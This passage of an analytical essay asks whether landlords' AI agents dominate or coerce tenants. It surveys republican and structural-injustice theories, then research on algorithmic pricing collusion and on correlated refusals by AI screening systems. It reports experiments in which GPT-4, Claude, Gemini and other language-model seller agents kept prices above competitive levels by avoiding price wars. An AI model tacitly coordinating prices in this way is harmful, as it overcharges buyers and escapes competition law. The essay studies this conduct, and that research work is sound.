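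Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reply that people need more than a shared wish to be able to act together. Suppose a woman jogs through a park every evening, and any two people who live nearby could overpower her. If two strangers among them both want to, they still can't do it together unless each knows that the other wants to, each knows that the other knows, and both can see a plan, such as where and when to meet. In a healthy society, even raising the subject is risky.

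Lovett and Pettit call a group a capable team if it has the necessary awareness and a plan and lacks only the wish to act, and they accept that such a team dominates. Their example is the white customers of a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. If each knew the others would help throw out a Black customer, they dominated him even if they let him drink his coffee in peace. Consumers affect prices together but without a joint purpose, so Lovett and Pettit call them a multitude.

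This is a good reply to the claim that everyone is always dominated. It also leaves citizens with the power to resist a government, as long as they know that others will back a protest. The case of the three benevolent masters is harder. Lovett and Pettit concede that the slave may have good reason to fear the masters if they could easily make a plan, but deny that the masters dominate him as a group until they are actually in a position to act together. It seems odd that his freedom from them could depend on whether they have exchanged contact details.

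### When combining is cheap

The 49 landlords, as described, are a multitude. To see what would make them more than that, we can use a game from Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*. Suppose that two landlords own all the flats in a smaller town and could keep out a household that once organised a rent strike. Each would gain v if the household stayed out, and taking part costs c. The plan fails unless both take part. If v is 5 and c is 2, the results for the first and second landlord are:

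| | Second takes part | Second does not |
|---|---|---|
| **First takes part** | 3, 3 | −2, 0 |
| **First does not** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

Each landlord will take part if they expect the other to, but not otherwise, however much they dislike the household. Ingham and Lovett say that a group can frustrate someone's choice only if its members would do so whenever they all cared enough. Landlords who don't expect each other to take part don't meet this condition, so they don't dominate the household as a group. The same goes for firms in a perfectly competitive market. They could raise the price by all cutting production, but none of them expects the others to do it.

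If a landlord in this game thinks the other will take part with probability p, its expected gain from joining is pv − c, so it should join only if p is greater than c/v, which here is 40 per cent. In the original town, the plan would need all 50 landlords, so each would need more than a 40 per cent chance that all 49 others would join. If their decisions are independent, each landlord would have to be more than 98 per cent sure of every other one. At 95 per cent, the chance that all 49 would join would be only 8 per cent.

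Neither Lovett and Pettit nor Ingham and Lovett discuss AI agents in these arguments, but the arguments extend to them fairly directly. An agent that can message 49 others in a second and exchange binding commitments with them can join a coalition more easily and be surer that the others will do their part. Two strangers in a park are harmless largely because they don't dare sound each other out, and agents may find it much easier to do so. But agents' messages can leave a record, so an agent that proposes a boycott might be easier for an inspector to catch than a landlord who suggests one in a pub.

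If agents can agree on a plan in a second, there is very little difference between having the power to combine and being able to get it. Ingham and Lovett suggest testing whether such a power matters by asking if anyone would act differently once it was common knowledge that the landlords would never use it. If tenants would then complain more freely about broken boilers, the power is already affecting them. But this worry is about what connected landlords could do next, and it doesn't show that 49 unconnected landlords got together to impose the condition.

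### Young's Sandy

Iris Marion Young thought someone can suffer an injustice even when there is no culprit. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she describes Sandy, a single mother of two who has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. Sandy can't afford to live near her job, so she buys a car and looks further away. She finds a flat, but the landlord wants three months' rent as a deposit, and she has spent her savings on the car. She and her children now face homelessness, although everyone she has dealt with has followed the rules.

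Young says this is unjust because ordinary, lawful behaviour adds up to a system that leaves many people at risk of losing their homes while others benefit. She doesn't think the people who take part in such a system are guilty, but she thinks they share a responsibility to change it. How much each person should do depends on their power, their privileges, their interest in change and their ability to act with others. In the rental town, the landlords have more power than the tenants, but the tenants have a strong interest in change, and 980 households could do a lot together.

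This describes the town well, but it gives the tenant nobody to sue. Martha Nussbaum raises another difficulty in her foreword to the book. If a landlord has a responsibility to help change things and does nothing for ten years, it is hard to see why we shouldn't blame him. Young's account could allow us to blame him for ignoring the problem, though not for having caused it alone.

### Hussain on markets that steer people

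Waheed Hussain went further, arguing that a market can be authoritarian even though nobody in it gives everyone orders. In *Freedom and the Invisible Hand*, Franklin-Hall (2025) sets out the argument of Hussain's book *Living with the Invisible Hand* and tries to find its strongest version.

Hussain imagines three mice in a maze. A scientist opens and closes doors so that the mice keep running into each other, although each mouse can always choose where to go. In a similar way, market prices keep changing what we can do and draw us into patterns we never judged to be good. Hussain compares this to a gym teacher who wants his pupils to run. He could order them to, or he could organise a football match and give the winners better grades. In the match, a pupil who stands still will soon have to chase an opponent, so they all run.

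Franklin-Hall thinks the mice are a poor comparison, because the scientist's goal has nothing to do with what the mice want. People in a market pursue their own goals, and an efficient market serves those goals. So it isn't enough to say that the market leads people into a pattern nobody intended. He finds two better complaints in the book. One is that prices hide things that citizens ought to be able to judge, such as whether a drug company tested its product properly. The other is that competition pressures people to act against their own judgement. An oil executive who refuses to drill for moral reasons may lose her job to someone who will.

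These complaints need different remedies. A label can help coffee drinkers who would pay more for beans from well-treated workers, but it won't necessarily relieve pressure on the companies. In the rental town, the lease already states the condition, and a label wouldn't add any open flats.

Competitive pressure could explain why even a considerate landlord asks for the records. If it stopped asking, it might attract the tenants whom all the other landlords had turned down. Franklin-Hall suggests asking how much competition we could justify to everyone affected. Having to work harder than you would like to keep your customers probably isn't grounds for a serious complaint, but losing any realistic chance of job security might be. The tenant's complaint is then about whether the rules are fair, and it doesn't depend on finding a coercer.

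### Do owners dominate just by owning?

Some republicans do think they can identify the dominators. Alex Gourevitch argues that owners of factories and other productive property dominate workers who have no reasonable alternative to working for one of them. Pettit and Lovett, by contrast, treat free exchange in a competitive market as a model of non-domination. In *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market*, Bryan (2022) defends Gourevitch's conclusion on broader grounds. Bryan argues that workers are dominated if they can't produce anything without other people's cooperation or permission, and depend on those people on terms that ignore the workers' interests. Even someone with a reasonable alternative to taking a job can be dominated in this way.

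Tenants seem to depend on landlords in a similar way, though Bryan is writing about work. If so, it doesn't help much that there are 50 landlords, because a household still needs one of them to agree.

Critics of this kind of view have two good objections. The first is that an employer who offers someone a job gives her an option she didn't have before, so it is hard to see how he interferes with her, even if he exploits her. The second is that owning a factory doesn't by itself give anyone power over workers. Owners need investors, lenders and customers to keep it running, so if depending on other people's cooperation is enough for domination, owners are dominated too.

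The point about investors applies better to factories than to flats. A landlord with a habitable flat can usually decide who lives in it without asking an investor, and if he loses the flat he probably still has a home. The point about offers is stronger, because a lease with the condition does give a homeless household an extra option. But it barely covers what happens after the household moves in. If the landlord can refuse to renew the lease because of something his agent reads, he can punish the household for what it writes.

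### What each account says about the town

None of these writers discussed the rental town, so the verdicts below are inferences about the town as first described, where the agents don't consult one another. Only Hale, who saw coercion in the enforcement of property rights, would clearly say that the landlords coerce the tenants.

| Account | Verdict on the condition | What would change the verdict |
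|---|---|---|
| Hayek | None of these, except perhaps coercion by the last landlord with empty flats | One owner for all the flats |
| Anderson | None of these before the tenants sign | A landlord or organised group with enough power over a household |
| Hale | Coercion | Landlords losing the right to keep people out |
| Cohen | None of these from his test alone, but the tenants are forced | Enough open flats |
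| Vrousalis | Domination by landlords, which the state upholds | Homes that don't depend on a landlord's permission |
| Simpson's argument about groups | Domination, but of everyone everywhere | Nothing, as long as people live near others |
| Lovett and Pettit | No domination by the 49 as a group, but possibly by a tenant's own landlord | Agents that are ready to act together |
| Bryan | Domination, if his account of work extends to housing | Secure housing that doesn't depend on landlords' cooperation |
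| Young | Injustice | Reforms that protect tenants from having to choose between privacy and a home |
| Hussain, as Franklin-Hall interprets him | Injustice, if the tenants couldn't reasonably accept the rules | Fairer limits on how landlords compete |

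## Finding out whether pricing agents raise prices without threats

The rental town example assumes that 49 agents can arrive at the same terms without consulting one another. Researchers have mostly studied whether software does anything like this by looking at prices, because economists can calculate the price that competition would produce and compare it with what sellers charge. They call a price above the competitive level supra-competitive.

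If two shops both charge far more than their costs, either could take the other's customers by charging a little less. Economists have traditionally given two explanations for why neither does. The shops may threaten to punish each other for undercutting, or they may be failing to maximise their profits. If these were the only explanations, a regulator could remove the threats and leave the rest to competition, because sellers have good reason to correct mistakes that lose them money. Neither explanation involves threats to customers, so a rule that protects only customers from threats wouldn't lower the price.

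### Algorithms that learn to punish

*Algorithmic collusion* (Dorner, 2021) describes how punishment can work between two firms. Each plans to respond to a price cut by the other with a larger, temporary cut of its own. Once both know this, undercutting may no longer benefit either firm, and the price can stay high even if they have never spoken. American courts generally don't treat this as illegal, because the Sherman Act forbids agreements to limit competition, not high prices as such. In a 1988 case, Judge Stephen Breyer gave the practical reason that a court can hardly order a firm to set its prices without regard to how its competitors will react.

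*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that software can learn by trial and error to punish. The software used Q-learning, which keeps a table of scores estimating how much profit each price will bring, now and later, in each situation. The program usually picks the price with the highest score, sometimes tries a random one, and updates the score based on the profit it makes. In the main experiment, two such sellers chose among 15 prices and remembered only both prices from the last round, so each had 3,375 scores to learn. They couldn't communicate and knew nothing about the market in advance.

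The paper measures the result by

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π is the average profit per seller, π_N is the profit under competition, and π_M is the profit if the two priced like a single monopolist. Competition gives 0 and a perfect cartel gives 1. Across 10,000 combinations of settings, Δ ranged from 0.7 to 0.9. When one seller cut its price, the other retaliated for a while, and then both gradually returned to the old price.

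These results fitted the older view well. Sellers with no memory, who couldn't punish anyone, earned only slightly more than under competition. In the case that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, a seller gave up only about 0.2 per cent of the profit it could have made against its rival's final strategy, so the high prices weren't much of a mistake. But with mid-range settings the sellers needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take about 97 years for two shops that changed their prices every hour.

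### A seller that cannot threaten

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that the older view is incomplete. In its basic model, two sellers offer the same product, which costs nothing to make. In each round, each seller chooses a price from the grid 1/k, 2/k, …, 1, where k is at least 20. The cheaper seller gets the whole sale, and the two split it if their prices are equal. The buyer always buys, so a monopolist would charge 1. If the sellers met only once, competition would bring the price down to at most 2/k, or 0.02 on a grid of 100 prices.

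The first seller uses a no-regret learning algorithm. Its regret is the difference between what it could have earned by posting the single best price in every round and what it actually earned, given the prices the other seller posted. An algorithm has no regret if, for every sequence of prices y₁, …, y_T from the other seller,

Σ u(xₜ, yₜ) ≥ maxₓ Σ u(x, yₜ) − r(T).

Here xₜ is the price the agent posts in round t, u is what it earns, and r(T)/T approaches zero as the number of rounds T grows. One common method gives every price a weight, raises the weights of prices that would have earned more, and picks prices at random according to their weights. This method is a sensible way to set prices in an unfamiliar market.

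The second seller draws its price from the same fixed distribution in every round. Nothing the first seller does changes that distribution, so the second seller can't reward or punish the first.

The theorem holds for any no-regret algorithm the first seller might use. If the second seller earns at least as much as it would by picking prices uniformly at random, both sellers earn a constant fraction of what a monopolist would earn, and the average price is a constant fraction of the monopoly price. "Constant" means that the fraction doesn't shrink to nothing as the grid gets finer, whereas the competitive price does. The proof has three steps:

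1. Against a fixed distribution, each price has the same expected earnings in every round. A seller without regret must therefore end up posting a best price in nearly every round.
2. If the second seller picks prices at random, the first seller's best price isn't low. By charging ½ it would earn about ¼, because the other seller charges more than ½ about half the time. No price below ¼ could earn that much. The first seller therefore leaves room for the second to undercut it and still make money.
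3. Suppose the second seller earns c per round on average. It must then charge at least c/2 in at least a fraction c/2 of the rounds, since otherwise it couldn't earn that much. So the first seller could have earned at least c²/8 by always charging c/2, and since it has no regret, it earns about that much or more.

The third step doesn't assume that the second seller uses a fixed distribution, so the theorem also covers cleverer second sellers, as long as they do at least as well as random pricing.

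### What buyers pay

If the second seller sets its price at random and we ignore the gaps in the grid, the first seller settles at ½ and earns ¼. The second makes a sale whenever its price is below ½, and earns ⅛ on average. Buyers therefore pay ⅜ on average, although competition would have brought the price close to zero.

The second seller can earn more by choosing its distribution carefully. Suppose its price exceeds p with probability

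1/(e·p), for p from 1/e up to 1,

where e is about 2.718 and 1/e is about 0.37. It never charges less than 0.37, and it charges the full monopoly price of 1 about 37 per cent of the time. If the first seller posts a price p in this range, just below 1 at most, it makes a sale with probability 1/(e·p) and earns

p × 1/(e·p) = 1/e.

It earns about 0.37 whichever of these prices it picks, and less if it goes below the range. But its choice makes a large difference to the other seller and to buyers:

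| First seller's price | First seller earns | Second seller earns | Buyers pay on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| Just under 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.74 |

In the last row, the second seller makes a sale whenever it charges less than 1. To find its average earnings, we add up its prices, weighted by how often it charges them:

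∫ p × 1/(e·p²) dp = (1/e) × ln e = 1/e, with p running from 1/e to 1.

Buyers then pay 2/e of the monopoly price, or about 74 per cent. The second seller can steer the first towards this outcome by charging the top price slightly more often, which makes a price just below it slightly better for the first seller than the others.

The number e appears because the second seller would earn v × ln(1/v) if its price distribution started at v and its price exceeded p with probability v/p. These earnings are largest when v is 1/e. With a lower v, the seller charges too little, and with a higher v, it loses too many sales to the first seller.

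These calculations agree with the paper's numerical results. On grids of up to 200 prices, each seller earned about (k − 1)/(e·k), which is 0.364 when k is 100. For k = 100, every price from 0.36 to 0.98 was equally good for the first seller. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues leave an exact formula for the grid as an open problem, so the smooth distribution used here is an approximation.

### Limits of the theorem

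The proof guarantees fractions much smaller than 74 per cent. It guarantees the second seller only 6/625 of the monopoly revenue, just under 1 per cent, and using that in the third step guarantees the first seller about 0.001 per cent. On a grid of 100 prices, the competitive price can be as high as 2 per cent of the monopoly price, so the case for high prices on a grid that coarse depends on the numerical results.

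The model also has only two sellers, and its buyers always buy, whatever the price. The paper extends the result to markets where the more expensive seller still makes some sales, provided that buyers are sensitive enough to price differences. But it assumes that a seller can serve everyone who wants to buy from it, which isn't true in the rental town. A landlord with 20 flats can't take over the market by cutting the rent, and since there are only as many flats as households, landlords could charge high rents without sophisticated software. The theorem is more worrying for markets where we would otherwise expect competition to keep prices down.

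High prices also depend on the two sellers behaving differently. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that if both use common kinds of no-regret algorithm, prices become competitive. The highest price on the grid always does worse than some lower price, so both sellers learn to avoid it. The next price down is then the highest in use, so they learn to avoid that too, and this repeats until prices are near the bottom of the grid.

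### Swap regret, and whether this is collusion

Some less common no-regret algorithms can keep prices high even when both sellers use them. Swap regret is a stricter standard that rules this out. Under this standard, a seller has regret if it would have earned more by replacing each price it posted with some other price, using the same replacement each time it posted that price.

Suppose a shop charges 40 on days when its rival charges 50, and 70 on days when its rival charges 80, and both kinds of day are equally common. The shop makes every sale and earns 55 a day on average. No single price would have earned more. Charging 49 every day would have earned 49 a day, and charging 79 every day would have earned 39.5, because the shop would have sold only half the time. The shop therefore has no ordinary regret. But if it had charged 49 whenever it charged 40, and 79 whenever it charged 70,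 it would have earned 64 a day, so its swap regret is 9 a day.

If both sellers' average swap regret shrinks to zero, prices must become competitive. In the worked example, the second seller's average swap regret stays far above zero. While the first seller charges just under 1, the second could earn nearly 1 by always charging slightly less, but it earns only 0.37. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, argue that an audit for swap regret would therefore detect the second seller.

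The second seller still has a good reason not to undercut all the time, because the first seller would learn to lower its price too and both would earn very little. When the first seller has no swap regret, the second can choose a fixed distribution of prices such that neither could do noticeably better in the long run by switching to another algorithm. So the second seller isn't failing to maximise its profit in the older view's sense.

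Whether the first seller's tendency to follow price cuts amounts to a threat depends on why it follows them. Dorner distinguishes between giving up profit to punish a rival and charging whatever now pays best. Firms in any competitive market do the latter, and it would be odd to call that a threat, even if the second seller expects it and keeps its prices high as a result.

Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, agrees that the prices aren't competitive but objects to calling this collusion. He argues that collusion needs at least two willing participants, and that the first seller only does what any good pricing algorithm would do. He also rejects the claim that the second seller behaves reasonably, because planning around a rival's future reactions is what regulation should prevent if we want competitive prices.

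He seems right about the word, but his correction makes the result more troubling for anyone looking for a culprit, because one seller alone can raise the price everyone pays. The other seller shares the gains, although it has agreed to nothing and may not know that it has a competitor. As Hartline notes, a regulator may also struggle to distinguish a seller who is manipulating the market from one who posts high prices out of ignorance. An audit for swap regret would count both as uncompetitive. But Hartline's survey *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) reports that when the auditor doesn't know the sellers' costs, high prices can pass for competitive prices between sellers with higher costs.

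### How common the problem is with simpler software

Most simple learning algorithms don't seem to keep prices high. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, tested algorithms that learn only from the profit they make at the price they chose. Most of them settled at or near competitive prices. Prices stayed higher only in markets where a few sellers all used the same version of certain algorithms, and mixing in a different algorithm quickly brought prices down.

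High prices can also come from honest mistakes. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies sellers who estimate demand with a wrong model and then choose the best price according to that model. One test models demand for rented flats in the United States. Tenants still pay the higher rent when the cause is a mistake, but a mistake may be easier to fix than a strategy that makes money.

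### Language models as sellers

Language models can set prices without years of practice in a market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents compete for 300 rounds. They told each agent to maximise its long-run profit, but didn't suggest that it should cooperate or punish anyone. They ran the experiment 21 times with each of two instructions. Prices rose above the competitive level with both, and were higher when the instruction repeated the importance of profit than when it mentioned that lower prices usually sell more. A company could therefore raise the prices its customers pay by choosing one instruction over another, without realising it.

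The agents' notes suggested that they wanted to avoid price wars. To test whether this affected their prices, the researchers rewound the runs to an early round and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged substantially more. When a rival cut its price, the agents also tended to lower theirs for several rounds. These sellers therefore behaved much as the older view would predict. The main results held with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

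In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) found much less retaliation in markets with four sellers. Lee used the cheapest models from four companies and ran each market 20 times, for 200 rounds each. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude sellers reached a Δ of 0.79, Gemini sellers 0.72 and DeepSeek sellers 0.24. GPT sellers' prices drifted past the monopoly level, so their customers paid the most, but the sellers lost so much business that their Δ was negative.

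After the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude sellers lowered their own price in response to a new undercut only about one time in five. Prices stayed high even though undercutting was rarely punished, and the sellers seem to have passed up profit. If all four sellers charged the monopoly price of 2.05, one that cut its price to 1.50 would raise its profit for that round from 0.20 to 0.34. The sellers may have kept prices high to avoid a price war that mostly wouldn't have happened. About a quarter of the Gemini sellers' notes mentioned price wars, though Lee warns that a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

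It is tempting to conclude that a variety of sellers would solve the problem. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, give some support for this. Their sellers mostly used DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model, and they varied how far ahead the sellers planned and what they knew:

| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
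| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two sellers with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| One patient seller and one Q-learning program that keeps adapting | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

But sellers running different models don't reliably compete harder than sellers running the same one. In Lee's experiment, markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers reached a Δ of 0.92, higher than either model reached alone. Across all the markets, mixing models made no significant difference. In the mixed markets, Gemini sellers pushed prices up by opening with the highest price, but their rivals gained more by charging a few cents less and taking more of the sales. A rule that fined the most profitable seller would often have fined one of these rivals instead of the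 seller that pushed prices up.

The information sellers see may matter more than the model they use. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, compared several setups of the same kind of agent. Agents that saw every past price, including their rival's, and chose a new price each round kept prices high, even when the products were identical and the cheaper seller took every sale. Agents that received summaries of their own results and updated their pricing only every 25 or 50 rounds moved close to competitive prices. Among changes tested one at a time, hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history had the largest effects, though each variant had only five runs and the results varied widely. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) likewise finds that, when sellers change their prices at different times,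 the outcome depends strongly on the information they use to set prices.

In one run by Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, a language model competed against a simple program that raised its price by one step after making a sale and lowered it by one step after failing to make one. From the third round on, the language model matched the program's price. The two then split the sales, which the program counted as making a sale, so it raised its price again. By round 21, both were charging the maximum. This was a single run, but the program's rule explains how prices could rise without either seller threatening the other.

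### Petrol stations and other real markets

In real markets, we rarely know what software a firm uses or what price it would have charged without it. The best-known evidence comes from Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), who studied how profit margins at German petrol stations changed after the stations adopted pricing software. Lee reports that where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had.

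If the software had only helped stations predict demand, we would expect a station that adopted it alone to gain too, so the pattern suggests that the software changed how the stations competed. But stations choose when to adopt software, and two neighbours might both do so when something else is raising their margins, such as new management or a rival closing down. Even if the software did cause the rise, we can't tell from margins whether the stations had learned to punish each other. The study also doesn't particularly support the theorem, which requires only one seller that learns. Keppo and colleagues suggest that different kinds of pricing program may fail to coordinate, which would explain why margins rose only when both stations had the software.

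Other field evidence is mixed. Lee cites research on Amazon sellers whose repricing patterns are consistent with collusion. Lee also cites a study by Brown and MacKay in which prices rose for everyone when only some sellers had faster pricing technology. Fish and colleagues cite a finding that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, though firms with growing markups may also be better able to afford it. In housing, Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, notes evidence that landlords' pricing software makes rents respond faster to the market, which can lower them in a downturn. The software could therefore also raise rents faster in a strong market.

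### When a high price bears on coercion

A high price is relevant to coercion only if people need the product and have no acceptable alternative to buying it at that price. If two shops use pricing agents that raise the price of perfume, their customers pay too much but can easily do without it. Evidence that pricing agents raise prices therefore doesn't by itself show that buyers are forced to pay, let alone coerced.

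Suppose a medicine costs €10 to supply, and the only two chemists in a remote town could charge up to €110 before anyone stopped buying it. In the worked example, patients would pay about €84 on average. A patient who would become seriously ill without the medicine and can't get it elsewhere is forced to pay what the chemists charge. She isn't forced to pay their price if a pharmacy in another town will post the medicine to her in time for €15, even if neither chemist lowers its price.

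The patient would have had to buy the medicine at €10 too, so her complaint has to be about the extra €74, just as the tenant's is about handing over her records, not about having to rent. Her complaint is strongest if paying the extra means going without something else she needs, such as heating. If she can easily afford it, she has still lost €74, but it would be an exaggeration to say the price had taken away much of her freedom.

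## Finding out whether similar AI systems refuse the same people

Someone whose rental application is refused can't get the flat by paying more, so she has to hope that the next landlord decides differently. But if the next landlord's agent runs on the same model or a similar one, it may refuse her for the same reason. Every landlord in town could lawfully turn her down this way without consulting the others, leaving her nowhere to rent. How likely this is depends on how often their agents refuse the same applicants.

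### Ten screeners

Suppose ten landlords' agents each refuse 20 per cent of applicants, and everyone applies to all ten. If the agents decide independently, the chance that all ten refuse a given person is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they all refuse the same people, the chance is one in five.

For a case in between, suppose a quarter of applicants have something unusual in their records, such as a gap in their rental history. Each agent refuses 70 per cent of these people and about 3.3 per cent of everyone else, which still comes to 20 per cent overall. Apart from this shared dislike of gaps, the agents decide independently. The chance that all ten refuse someone is then about

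0.25 × 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.007,

or one in 140.

| How the agents decide | Share each agent refuses | Average refusals per applicant | People per million whom all ten refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 20% | 2 | 0.1 |
| With a shared dislike of gaps | 20% | 2 | About 7,000 |
| Identically | 20% | 2 | 200,000 |

An inspector who looked only at each agent's refusal rate couldn't tell these three towns apart. Error rates have the same problem. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, imagine three companies that each wrongly reject two of ten great candidates, an error rate of 20 per cent. If all three reject the same two candidates, those two get no offers. If each rejects a different two, everyone gets at least two offers.

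### Early evidence of shared failures

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed measuring the overlap by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed people independently. A ratio of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce. In the table, the ratio is 1 in the top row, about 69,000 in the middle and nearly 2 million at the bottom. With many screeners, the ratio can be enormous even if very few people are affected, so it is best to also report the share of people whom every system fails.

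They then tested whether systems that share components fail the same people. For example, they trained models on American census data to predict whether someone had a job, a low income or health insurance. Models trained on the same people's records generally failed more of the same people than models trained on separate samples, although their error rates were nearly identical. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects. In tests on photographs of celebrities, the failures of models built on a shared foundation model overlapped less than those of models trained from scratch. A common supplier is therefore a good reason to look for shared refusals, but it doesn't prove they exist.

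Toups and colleagues studied commercial systems for recognising speech, facial expressions and the sentiment of a text. On one set of spoken digits, three companies' systems had error rates of 22, 26 and 47 per cent. If their errors were independent, all three would fail on about 2.7 per cent of recordings, but all three failed on 12.9 per cent. All 11 datasets showed some excess of shared failures.

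Improving the systems did little to reduce the number of cases they all got wrong. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system for judging sentiment became more accurate on one dataset. It fixed 78 errors that both rival systems also made, but it began to make 78 others that they made too, so the number of cases that all three got wrong stayed the same.

People's judgments can be less varied than those of AI systems. When Toups and colleagues compared two dermatologists with two models on 656 pictures of skin lesions, the dermatologists' successes and failures overlapped even more than the models' did.

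### Different language models, similar mistakes

Landlords could try to avoid shared refusals by using models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how often different models make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, even if they came from different companies.

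The researchers also had 20 models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms decided independently, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of these applicants were probably poor fits for the job, so we shouldn't count all of them as mistakes. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. If more accurate models still tend to share more errors, today's better models could make more of the same mistakes, but that needs testing.

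### Four million job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real decisions. It uses records from pymetrics, a company whose software screened about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to recognise people who played like that employer's current employees. The models advised against 42 per cent of applications on average, and the employer would then probably reject the applicant without further consideration.

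Of the people who applied for four jobs, 10 per cent got no recommendation for any of them. Of those who applied for ten, 4 per cent got none. If every model had independently refused 42 per cent of applicants, the figures would have been about 3 per cent and 0.02 per cent. This comparison is rough because some jobs are harder to get than others, but the observed rates also exceed the paper's own baseline, which uses each job's actual refusal rate, at every number of applications. One likely reason is that people could take the tests only once every 330 days, so a poor result could count against someone for most of a year.

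For contrast, the paper reanalyses an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large American firms. The share of applicants whom every firm passed over was about what we would expect if the firms had decided independently. I think this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the experimenters had designed the CVs to be about equally appealing, so employers had little reason to pass over the same ones. The reanalysis also had to treat CVs with the same name and a few other shared details as one person.

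The pymetrics data don't show whether the rejected applicants would have been good at the jobs, or how often employers ignored the software's advice. But the researchers could simulate what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. They ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, and every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. When the simulation limited applicants to jobs linked to the ones they had actually applied for, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1 per cent, whereas ten would have been enough if the models' decisions had been independent.

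### Why firms might share a model anyway

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that using the best available model can be sensible for each firm and still make the overall result worse. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two firms choose in random order from three candidates, one of them outstanding. Each firm's own model ranks her first 60 per cent of the time, second 20 per cent and last 20 per cent. A better model, available to both firms, ranks her first 70 per cent of the time, second 15 per cent and last 15 per cent.

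If the firms use their own models, the firm that chooses first misses her 40 per cent of the time. When it does, the other firm chooses between her and one weaker candidate and misses her 30 per cent of the time, so both miss her 12 per cent of the time. If they use the shared model, both miss her whenever it ranks her last, which happens 15 per cent of the time. Yet each firm is better off with the shared model whatever the other does. A firm that switches alone raises its chance of hiring her from 44 to 50.5 per cent, and one that switches after the other raises it from 40.5 to 42.5 per cent.

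The loss in this example is small. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) cites a later result that limits such losses: if firms can freely choose their models, the overall quality of hiring is never less than half of the best possible.

### When an arbitrary refusal becomes a wrong

So far we have only counted refusals. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that arbitrary refusals can become wrong when they happen systematically. Their argument starts from the claim that one arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but he doesn't owe it to applicants to run his business well. (Refusing someone because of her race is different, and wrongs her even if only one employer does it.)

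But if every employer uses the same purple-shoelace rule, people without purple shoelaces lose access to a whole area of life. Creel and Hellman think that excluding someone from so much needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule can't supply one because it doesn't even serve the employers. They think even a sensible rule may not be enough if the exclusion is severe. On this view, fifty refusals can be objectionable together even if none wrongs the applicant on its own. Nozick's defenders would deny this about the rental town.

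Hedden and Raghavan's best objection is that sharing a model needn't increase the number of people left out. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether the employers use one model or 90. The first firm's second choice may get the next firm's job, because that firm's first choice has already been hired. A shared model also doesn't make any particular person more likely to miss out if we know nothing about how the models rank people. With three candidates and two jobs, a shared model can rank the candidates in six ways, and a given candidate misses out in two of them. With two separate models there are 36 combinations, and she misses out in 12, so her chance of missing out is one in three either way.

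Applicants may even benefit when firms share a model. In a simulated market with 60 applicants and 30 jobs, Kim and colleagues found that successful applicants got jobs they liked better when all the firms used one model, because they had more offers to choose from. People who could send many applications also had less of an advantage over those who couldn't.

The objection about numbers is right when employers fill a fixed number of places, but it doesn't cover decisions with a fixed pass mark. A lender can refuse everyone below a certain score and leave the money unlent. In the rental town, if all 50 agents refuse the same 200 households outright, 200 flats stay empty. Landlords who are losing rent will probably lower their standards, unless newcomers are waiting to move in.

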